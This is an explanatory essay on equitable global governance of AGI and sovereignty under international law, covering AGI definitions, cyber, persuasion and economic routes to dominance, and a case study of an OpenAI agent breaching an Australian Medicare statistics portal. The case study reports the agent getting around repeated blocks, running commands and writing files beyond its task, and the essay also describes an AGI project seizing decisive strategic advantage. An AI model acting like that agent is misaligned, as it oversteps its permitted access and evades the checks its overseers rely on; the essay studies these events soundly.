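# Equitable Global Governance of AGI and the Sovereignty Questions It Raises for International Law

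## What AGI is and what sovereignty means in international law

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A small number of companies, nearly all of them in the United States and China, are trying to build it. Equitable global governance of AGI would mean rules and institutions that give every country a share of the gains, a say in how AGI is controlled and protection from the harm it might do. No such arrangement exists yet, but international law already sets rules for how states deal with one another, and it starts from the idea that each state governs itself. How that law would apply to AGI depends partly on what AGI is, and the people who work on it disagree about that.

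### Definitions of AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains one of the best-known definitions of AGI, which Caporal quotes in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) replaces this economic test with a psychological one, under which an AGI must match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking. Testers give the machine the kinds of test that psychologists use on people and combine the results into a score from 0 to 100%, where 100% counts as AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts about the future, uses a third definition. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, it asked its panel to imagine a system that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work,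 for no more than five times what a person costs.

Whether a system qualifies as AGI can depend on which of these definitions is used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult test to the systems that researchers scored in 2025, and the systems fail. The test requires them to match such an adult in every ability, but their abilities were "jagged", strong on knowledge and very weak on storing long-term memories. The test also omits the ability to act independently, which OpenAI's charter requires. A future system that passes the test but cannot run a project unsupervised could therefore be AGI by that definition but not by OpenAI's.

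Some researchers reject human ability as the standard for AGI. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people's schooling, culture and access to tools differ so much. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) denies that human thinking is general and proposes measuring how fast a system learns new tasks instead. These objections probably matter more to theorists than to lawyers, since courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable" every day. But courts can do so because they have the authority to apply those standards, and no international body has that authority over the word "AGI".

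People also confuse the range of a system's abilities with their level. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told him that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, a researcher who championed the idea of AGI early on, told him that today's systems still don't qualify because a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the entire internet to learn.

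Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as calling it "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". The Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises a more usable definition from Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind: a system that reliably outperforms large teams of specialists on tasks that take people years. Genewein also thinks that running AGI faster and in many more copies might be enough to reach some forms of superintelligence. If he is right, superintelligence could follow soon after AGI.

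At the end of 2026, estimates of how close frontier models (the most capable in existence) were to AGI ranged from "already there" to 25 years away. Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both said in September that AGI had arrived or nearly arrived, though AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man defined it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected it by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in the spring, gave a median of 2050. In November, two expert groups certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859, that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with the company's model Claude, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*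 (2026). Elon Musk called the proof the arrival of superintelligence, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

Legislators have begun to use the term anyway. In December 2025, the US Congress enacted a defence statute that, according to Lawfare, creates a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced systems such as AGI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives January 31, 2027 as the deadline for the committee's report. Officials can plan without a precise definition, but a treaty duty to share AGI's income, or to halt work before reaching AGI, would be harder to apply without one, because the parties would have to know when the duty begins. A state that wanted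 to escape the duty could favour whichever definition its own systems don't meet.

### Three meanings of "AI sovereignty"

Politicians and scholars use the phrase "AI sovereignty" for at least three different things, and a good deal of argument at cross purposes follows.

Lawyers usually use "sovereignty" to mean legal sovereignty, a state's right under international law to govern its territory without interference by other states. The rule of non-intervention protects this right by forbidding states to coerce one another in matters that each is free to decide, such as its choice of government. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* offers the example of a state that uses AI to influence another country's elections. Such influence may not always break the rule, because the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated coercion as the core of the wrong in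 its 1986 judgment between Nicaragua and the United States. An AI system that alters vote counts easily meets that test, but a flood of AI-written posts that changes voters' minds may not, because it's hard to say whom the posts coerced.

In industrial strategies, governments tend to use "sovereignty" to mean technological sovereignty, a state's practical ability to build, run or choose AI systems without another state's permission. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (Srivastava and Bullock, 2024) quotes India's declaration that it "must have our own sovereign AI" and a French government commission's 2024 warning that the country's lag in AI "undermines our sovereignty". The French commission was complaining about dependence, not a violation of France's legal rights. Srivastava and Bullock doubt that India can meet its aim, and they observe that Nvidia, an American company,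 presents its own chips as essential to any country's sovereign AI. A data centre in Mumbai built with Nvidia chips would reduce India's dependence on foreign models but not on foreign hardware.

The phrase can also express a worry about who governs. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, whom Srivastava and Bullock cite, describe a "technopolar" order in which technology companies hold the kind of power that only states once held. For example, NSO Group, a private firm, sells spyware for the sort of surveillance that state intelligence services used to conduct themselves. Some people extend the worry to AI systems. Srivastava and Bullock consider autonomous AI that takes part in government decisions and may conflict with the aims of the people and organisations that built it. They expect companies and states to compete and cooperate at once, rather than companies to replace states. The European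 Union already does both. It asserts authority over largely foreign AI infrastructure through its AI Act, and it relies on the big platforms to help regulate themselves under its Digital Services Act.

A country can therefore keep its full legal sovereignty while renting every AI system it uses from abroad. A state can bring a claim if another state violates its legal rights, but a state that merely depends on foreign suppliers has to build, buy or bargain for the systems it needs, and one that fears the power of companies needs regulators strong enough to constrain them. *Global Minds, Local Governance*, an essay in the *University of Illinois Law Review*'s online edition, suggests dividing sovereignty into layers for applications, data and algorithms. A government could then keep control over how hospitals use AI and where patient records go, while accepting that the underlying model comes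 from elsewhere. The proposal is sensible for ordinary software, but it is less clear how useful control over applications would be if one model did most of a country's intellectual work.

### How international law works

States, rather than a parliament, make international law, mostly by agreeing to it, and the Statute of the International Court of Justice lists the main forms. Treaties are written agreements that bind the states that join them. The Council of Europe, for instance, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in 2024, and a state that never ratifies it has no obligations under it. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them in the belief that they are law. Habit alone is not enough. Heads of state greet each other with honour guards, but nobody thinks the law requires it. The Statute also lists general principles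 of law, such as good faith, which legal systems around the world have in common.

Customary international law on AI is thin so far because custom develops from what states do and say over time. Cyber operations offer a partial model. Just Security recounts that several governments have published statements on how they think existing rules apply to these operations, and that groups of experts have written manuals. The manuals are not binding, but they give governments specific positions to accept or dispute.

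Much of what governments have agreed about AI is soft law, meaning declarations, principles and resolutions that guide states without binding them. *Global Minds, Local Governance* lists principles from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20, along with the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence of November 2021, which it regards as the broadest agreement among governments on AI ethics. Governments favor soft law for AI because the technology changes quickly and treaties take years, but a state that ignores a recommendation breaks no law.

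All of this rests on Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, which founds the organisation on "the principle of the sovereign equality of all its Members". This equality is legal. The United States and Tuvalu have the same basic rights, each casts one vote in the UN General Assembly, and neither can legislate for the other. In AGI governance, sovereign equality gives a small state standing to object when a powerful one interferes in its affairs, but it also lets a leading AI state decline any new treaty, however many others sign.

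The UN Security Council is the main exception to the rule of consent, because its decisions can bind every member. But each of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and no world police force carries out its judgments. Even Just Security, which is broadly optimistic about international law, calls its means of enforcement "notoriously scarce". Enforcement is largely left to the injured state, which may impose sanctions or take countermeasures (normally unlawful steps that the law permits in order to make a wrongdoer stop). These measures help some states less than others. For example, a small economy's countermeasures against the country that supplies its AI would probably hurt the small economy more.

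Most of these rules also bind states, not companies, which is a problem because companies are building AGI. Individuals can commit international crimes, and companies have what Just Security calls a social responsibility to respect human rights, which is weaker than a legal duty. A treaty on AGI would ordinarily bind OpenAI or DeepSeek only after the United States or China made it domestic law. Two doctrines narrow this gap. Attribution treats some private conduct as the conduct of a state, and due diligence obliges a state to take reasonable steps against serious harm to others from activity under its jurisdiction.

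### Whether the existing rules are enough

Lawyers who write about AI start from two broad positions. The first, set out in Just Security's essay, is that existing international law already applies to AI because it is technology-neutral. The International Court of Justice took the same approach to nuclear weapons in 1996, when it advised that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses. The essay argues that most rules are general enough to cover new facts through "evolutionary interpretation", so states should work out what present law requires before they decide whether they need a treaty. It also warns that technology may make a new treaty outdated, and that states seeking consensus may weaken protections they are already bound to provide.

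*Global Minds, Local Governance* argues the opposite, calling the present mix of national laws, regional schemes and soft law "inadequate", partly because existing legal categories don't fit AI. World trade law treats goods and services differently, but an AI system combines hardware, software and service. Investment law protects "investments", but it is unsettled whether training data counts as one. The essay proposes binding international agreements on foundational principles, separate rules for particular sectors, and common technical standards, with room for each country to adapt them.

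The Just Security essay and *Global Minds, Local Governance* disagree less than they appear to. The first leaves open whether existing law has gaps, and the second would base any new system on human rights law. They differ on what to do first and on how much a general rule achieves when no institution exists to apply it. Neither essay is mainly about AGI; their examples include election interference, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons. This focus matters because general rules handle misuse much better than they handle advantage. A lawyer could cite existing rules against a state that used AGI to break into another's power grid, but it is much less clear which rule anyone could invoke against a state that used AGI lawfully to grow far richer and stronger than all others.

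*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) takes a middle course, recommending targeted agreements on separate problems, with armed conflict as the most promising candidate. It doubts that any one institution could or should regulate something as widespread as AI. States have less to bargain over when the subject is narrower, so they are more likely to agree. But this approach may leave no forum for the largest question, how to divide the gains.

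### What "equitable" means

The word "equitable" covers three different demands in this debate. A government can satisfy one and fail the others.

Equal benefit concerns what countries receive: access to the systems, a share of the income, or the means to build their own. *Global Minds, Local Governance* proposes an international programme to transfer AI technology to developing countries, partly to answer charges of "digital colonialism" over the concentration of AI in the United States and China. In practice, most people who ask for equal benefit want larger shares for countries that start with less, because identical access to a model is of little use in a district without reliable electricity.

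Equal voice concerns who decides. The same essay calls for inclusive forums, and Just Security asks how negotiators can include the views of the Global South, roughly the world's poorer countries, from the outset. Sovereign equality supplies a ready formula of one vote per state, but it applies to states rather than people. Tuvalu has about ten thousand people and India more than 1.4 billion, so giving each country one vote does not give a Tuvaluan and an Indian the same influence.

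Equal protection from harm concerns who bears the risk. Countries with no AI company are still exposed to what other countries' AI systems do. Thezvi's *AI #197* records that in early December 2026 the US government and eight large technology companies called for a rapid switch to new forms of encryption after advances in cryptography. Banks and ministries everywhere rely on the older forms, and those with the fewest engineers will take longest to replace that encryption.

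These aims can conflict. A company that publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spreads the benefit widely but also lets criminals use the model. A rich state could give every country free access to its AGI without giving any of them a say in how it behaves. Many governments would accept that offer, at least at first, and it would make them more dependent.

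## How a lead in AGI could become power over other countries

A country that leads in AI gains power over others only if it can turn the lead into something they fear or need. Researchers describe five main ways to do this: breaking into other states' computers, gaining a military advantage, persuading foreign populations, renting AI to governments that come to depend on it, and growing its economy much faster than other countries do. They have tested hacking and persuasion in experiments, but the cases for military and economic dominance rest mostly on arguments and simulations.

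Only the United States and China are now well placed to try to turn a lead in AGI into power over other countries. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability remain concentrated mainly in those two countries. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, names China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as leading open-weight models. The closed models that did best in its 2026 cyber tests came from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Cost keeps most other countries out. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) puts global spending on cloud infrastructure at an annual rate of about $410 billion in late 2025, more than the yearly output of most countries.

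### Cyber operations

An attacker can use a model and computing time to get into a target's network, then copy secrets, switch systems off or threaten to do either. A shortage of skilled hackers has limited such attacks, but recent tests suggest that it may not for much longer.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether AI can find its own way into a well-designed company network with no planted weaknesses. The simulated network, Zero Energy, is that of a fictional research company, with encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The models started without login details and had to take over the research department's Windows systems. OpenAI's two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*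 (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a configuration error let the models pose as machines inside the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

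AI models' cyber capabilities have improved quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert, and tracks the length of the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months three months earlier. The research firm Lyptus, using different tests, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

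A lead is worth most before other countries get equivalent models, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair their own weaknesses. A thousand intrusion runs at $168 each would cost $168,000, which almost any government could afford, but most governments lack the model. Whether such an intrusion breaks international law depends partly on who ran it.

### Military advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and its note *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first AGI project might gain such an advantage. The project's governing board controls the AGI by deciding what it obeys. If the AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the project might automate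 nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had chosen to create one.

Forethought calls this speculative, and I think the disarming is the most doubtful part. The note doesn't explain how even a superintelligent adviser would neutralise another state's nuclear weapons, and a state that keeps those weapons can still deter an attack. Other countries could also resist earlier, by threatening war or withholding parts the leader needs to make chips until it shares the model. Some might steal the model or attack the project before it succeeds, regardless of the law on pre-emptive strikes.

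Whether a lead in AGI becomes power over other countries depends largely on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid progress lasts, and how little the leading project needs from outsiders. A private company is less likely than a government to become dominant, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. The AISI results matter because a state that can disable an enemy's networks has a military advantage before it builds any new weapons. But armies also need factories, fuel and supplies, and a test on a simulated office network is little evidence of how fast AI could provide them.

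### Mass persuasion

AI could also help a government influence people abroad without attacking anything. The government would need a persuasive model and a way to reach people, and could then change their opinions or behaviour, perhaps including how they vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, later updated) tested how persuasive AI is in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again.

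The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Later, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, and it still won by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving false information.

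The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money away. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any amount of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate. Participants were volunteers whose chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, far more attention than most people would give a foreign government's chatbot. A government that wanted to swing an election would probably need to reach voters shortly before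 they voted, or repeatedly.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could gain influence even if everyone had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A country whose citizens mostly use foreign chatbots is exposed to this influence even if no foreign government runs a campaign there.

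### Dependence on rented AI

Most organisations use the best models over the internet, through a connection the developer controls. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Inequality* that this saves users the expense of running the systems but gives them limited control over updates and makes them rely on the provider for access. A provider, or a government that can give it orders, can therefore raise prices, change what the model does or cut customers off. These actions would do more harm to a country that relies on the model for more of its work.

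Britain faced a mild form of this in late 2026. It has no major AI developer of its own, and AISI relies on voluntary agreements to test new models before release. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI had already disclosed that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but added, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed." Britain is a close American ally with a respected testing institute, so countries with less to offer have more reason to worry about access.

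Buyers have some choice, which Chatham House describes as one between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones. Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model that a country runs on its own machines, though the country may still depend on foreign chips. A supplier that cuts off a customer also loses income and gives every other customer a reason to look for alternatives, which weakens future threats. These practical limits apply whatever the law permits a supplier's government to do.

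### Faster economic growth

A country could also come to dominate by getting richer, without hacking, attacking or threatening anyone. Suppose it starts with a share s of world output and grows at a yearly rate g, while the rest of the world grows at h. After t years its share is:

s(1+g)^t / [s(1+g)^t + (1−s)(1+h)^t]

A country's share of world output is its own output divided by the world's. The United States now produces about 25% of world output. If a country of that size grew by 20% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce more than half of the world's output in a little over seven years.

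These rates are illustrative, and no large economy has sustained 20% growth for a decade. The result is very sensitive to them, as the table shows for a country that starts at 25%.

| Leader's yearly growth | Rest of the world's yearly growth | Share after 10 years | Share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 61% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 44% | 66% |
| 20% for five years, then 3% | 3% | 42% | 42% |
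| 6.8% | 3% | 32% | 41% |

The last row is based on a growth model by RAND, an American research organisation, in which adopting AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. Even if the leader kept that whole advantage to itself, it would produce less than half of the world's output after 20 years.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a more extreme possibility, in which growth keeps accelerating. With AGI and robots, a country could quickly turn extra income into extra workers, which it can't do today, and those workers would produce income to pay for still more workers. In the essay's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy three times as large grows three times as fast and the gap keeps widening.

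Countries that trade freely grow like one large economy, so if the countries producing 75% of world output traded with one another, they would outgrow a leader producing 25%. The leader, or a bloc of allies, therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought notes that the United States and its allies already have more than half. Cutting off trade would lower output, because no country makes everything it needs. But if it reduced everyone's output to a third, the leader's share would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover quickly.

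Forethought is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology. They can take products apart, hire spies or train their own models on answers from the leader's AI. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI could guide German workers as they build robots in German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the United States or China could probably outgrow the world, but only through a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. It thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to hold back authoritarian countries, and that such a bloc could do this without breaking any international norm.

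### Whether a lead would last

Sytsma simulated the contest between a leader and a follower 4,000 times, varying how easily technology spreads, how much AI improves itself and how quickly income turns into new hardware. The leader began with a head start of three months to two years. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital adjusted, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's by year 20.

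These percentages depend on the assumptions Sytsma chose, so they aren't probabilities of real outcomes. Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Any value above zero means that a technological lead reinforces itself, so about five-eighths of the runs started with that assumption, and 96% of the 100-fold gaps came from those runs. The simulation shows that extreme dominance follows fairly easily if AI can greatly speed up its own improvement, but it provides no evidence on whether AI will do so.

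Sytsma tested a package of measures that followers could use to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion, starting once the leader was five times richer. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in about two-thirds of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 6% of the cases with it. Waiting to see whether a lead becomes dangerous is therefore a poor strategy if AI is starting to automate AI research.

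The argument that AI capabilities will spread to other countries starts with open-weight models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A country that is half a year behind and catching up seems unlikely to be permanently dominated, but it still has much less capable models. When the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks only about a third to a half as long as the leading model can. As progress speeds up, the same delay produces a larger gap in capability.

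Adoption also takes time to affect the economy. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites research showing that workers took up chatbots rapidly, but that the effects on earnings and hours were small in the first years. Construction is slower still. According to Sytsma's sources, a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted because of regulation and physical bottlenecks. If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right to expect AGI around 2050, other countries have decades to prepare.

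A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that spying and copying happen at a human pace. If AI research moved many times faster, stolen designs would be out of date before anyone could use them, and the commenter thinks a head start of years, or perhaps months, could be enough. I find this persuasive for software but much less so for the factories, power stations and mines that the leader also has to build. A short lead looks unlikely to become permanent unless AI can speed up physical production as well as research.

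### The Invisibility Hypothesis

Even if AI spreads among the leading economies, it could still leave much of the world behind. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that the first danger for many people in the Global South is exclusion, which could come well before machines take their jobs. As AI systems take over decisions about credit, insurance, supply contracts and public programmes, they will favour people whose identity, transactions and work they can verify from digital records. A street trader who deals in cash may run a sound business and still be invisible to such a system. If she is refused a loan, she can't build the repayment record that would have helped her next application.

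Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures. In the best, cheap expert knowledge reaches everyone, and where a person is born no longer matters. In the worst, automated economies have no use for poor countries' labour or markets, only for their land and natural resources. They think the most likely outcome is in between, a more intense version of today's inequality in which wealthy people in poor countries stay connected while informal workers gradually drop out.

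The paper is conceptual and presents no new data, so its hypothesis still needs testing. A researcher could compare how often AI-based and human lenders reject informal businesses that later prove able to repay. Sharp and colleagues cite some research that points the other way, showing that ChatGPT spread rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, well beyond earlier and more technical AI tools. But a person could easily use a chatbot and still be invisible to a bank's AI.

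The hypothesis also bears on how much bargaining power a country keeps. Colonial powers needed the people they exploited, who had some leverage because they could refuse to work. Forethought's argument for diffusion relies on a similar need, since the leader wants to use German workers and factories, which gives Germany something to bargain with. A country with few factories, whose workers the leader doesn't need, has much less to bargain with, even if every AI model is free to download.

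## When a company's AI agent breaks into another state's systems

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself) entered non-public parts of an Australian government website. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site. The intrusion did little harm, but it is a good test of international law because a private company's software entered a state's computers and no government appears to have wanted this.

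### What happened in Australia

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. The company had asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, and expected it to use published statistics. The model had trouble finding them. It found a way into the non-public part of the service and searched system information and source code there for the figure. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account.

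Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, announced the breach on September 24. He said that the agent had run into repeated blocks, found ways around them and written files to the server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the email in which OpenAI's security team told the government that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The team wrote that it had no evidence of access to credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The company has consistently denied that the model saw any patient's records.

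OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by August 12, during a review that followed its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1, but the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. On September 10 the company emailed a public tip-off mailbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. Staff found the email a day and a half later, confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline. Albanese's office heard about the breach on September 19.

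A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on October 6. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised for the delay. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

Australian ministers discussed the breach as a problem of domestic law. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Marles said it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The federal police later told the committee that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not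 directly answer a journalist who asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law. The broadcaster ABC concluded that OpenAI had probably committed no offence, according to Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026), but no court has ruled on this.

The wording of the criminal law probably explains ABC's conclusion. One of the main hacking offences in Australia's Criminal Code requires a person to intend to access restricted data and to know that the access is unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing until August, it is hard to identify anyone who meets that test. A government review therefore suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm, for companies that develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to stop the harm. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but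 several only commit it to considering changes. Recommendation 3, which Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

Albanese complained to Altman, but neither he nor his ministers are reported to have accused the United States of breaking international law. There are good legal reasons for that restraint, though some are stronger than others.

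### Whether the intrusion broke a rule of international law

A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this two-part test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. Whether the state must have intended the harm depends on the obligation. OpenAI is not a state, so the simplest way to look for a breach is to imagine that an American government agency had done what OpenAI's agent did.

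The obvious complaint would be that the agency had violated Australia's sovereignty. All governments accept that states are sovereign and that more specific rules, such as non-intervention, follow from this. They disagree about whether a cyber operation that breaks none of these rules can still be unlawful because it infringes sovereignty.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by experts at the invitation of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, concludes under Rule 4 that a state's cyber operation can violate another state's sovereignty in two ways. The first is by causing enough harm on the other state's territory. The experts agreed that physical damage is enough and that making equipment stop working can be, but they couldn't agree about anything milder. The second is by interfering with functions that belong to government, such as holding elections or collecting taxes,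 even if the operation damages nothing.

By that standard, the Medicare intrusion was probably not a violation. Nobody has reported damage to the server, and the portal went offline three months later because Services Australia switched it off. Writing a file to someone else's server changes it slightly, and the experts disagreed about whether changes like that are violations. The agent doesn't seem to have interrupted the publication of health statistics. The experts also thought that spying by computer in peacetime is not unlawful in itself, and an agency that broke in to read spending data would have been doing something very similar.

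Some governments set a much lower threshold. France's armed forces ministry wrote in 2019 that any unauthorised entry by a state into French systems may violate French sovereignty. Under the African Union's 2024 common position, a state acts unlawfully if it enters computer infrastructure on another state's territory without permission, whether or not it causes harm. If either view is right, our imaginary American agency broke the law as soon as it got past the public page.

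Britain takes the opposite view. In 2018 its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that the general principle of sovereignty creates no specific rule on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The Pentagon's chief lawyer, Paul Ney, came close to that position in 2020 when he said that states had not done or said enough to establish a general ban on entering foreign networks without consent.

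The case for a separate rule rests largely on older judgments about physical territory. In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that American flights over Nicaragua violated its sovereignty, and it also found unlawful intervention. A defender of the British view can answer that an aircraft is physically present in another country's airspace, while a command typed in San Francisco is not. States also constantly enter each other's networks to gather intelligence. This may show that they think it lawful, or only that they prefer to do it secretly and complain selectively. Because they hide these operations, the practice gives little evidence of what they believe the law to be.

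The African Union's position would most benefit countries with weak cyber defences, because they could object to an intrusion without first proving damage that they may lack the engineers to find. Countries that do a lot of spying would have to give up more.

Non-intervention is a firmer rule, but it doesn't help Australia here. It requires coercion in a matter that the target state is free to decide. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ found such coercion in the arming, training and financing of the contras, rebels trying to overthrow Nicaragua's government. Australia is free to decide its health spending, but the agent was searching for a statistic about skin medicines, and nobody was trying to make Australia spend more or less on them.

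Some governments now define coercion more broadly. Australia's published position covers acts that effectively deprive a state of the ability to control or govern inherently sovereign matters, and gives serious disruption of the financial system as an example. If an agent shut down Medicare payments, that might count as coercion even if nobody issued a demand, but copying non-public files from a statistics page clearly wouldn't.

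### Whether it was the United States' act

Even if the intrusion would have been unlawful had a state carried it out, Australia has a claim against the United States on this ground only if the law attributes OpenAI's conduct to the United States. Four of the Commission's articles are relevant to attribution.

Article 4 makes a state responsible for its organs, such as ministries, armies, courts and police forces. OpenAI is a private company, and American law does not make it a state organ. The ICJ has accepted that a body without official status can be an organ in practice, but only if it depends completely on the state. OpenAI has its own investors, customers and management.

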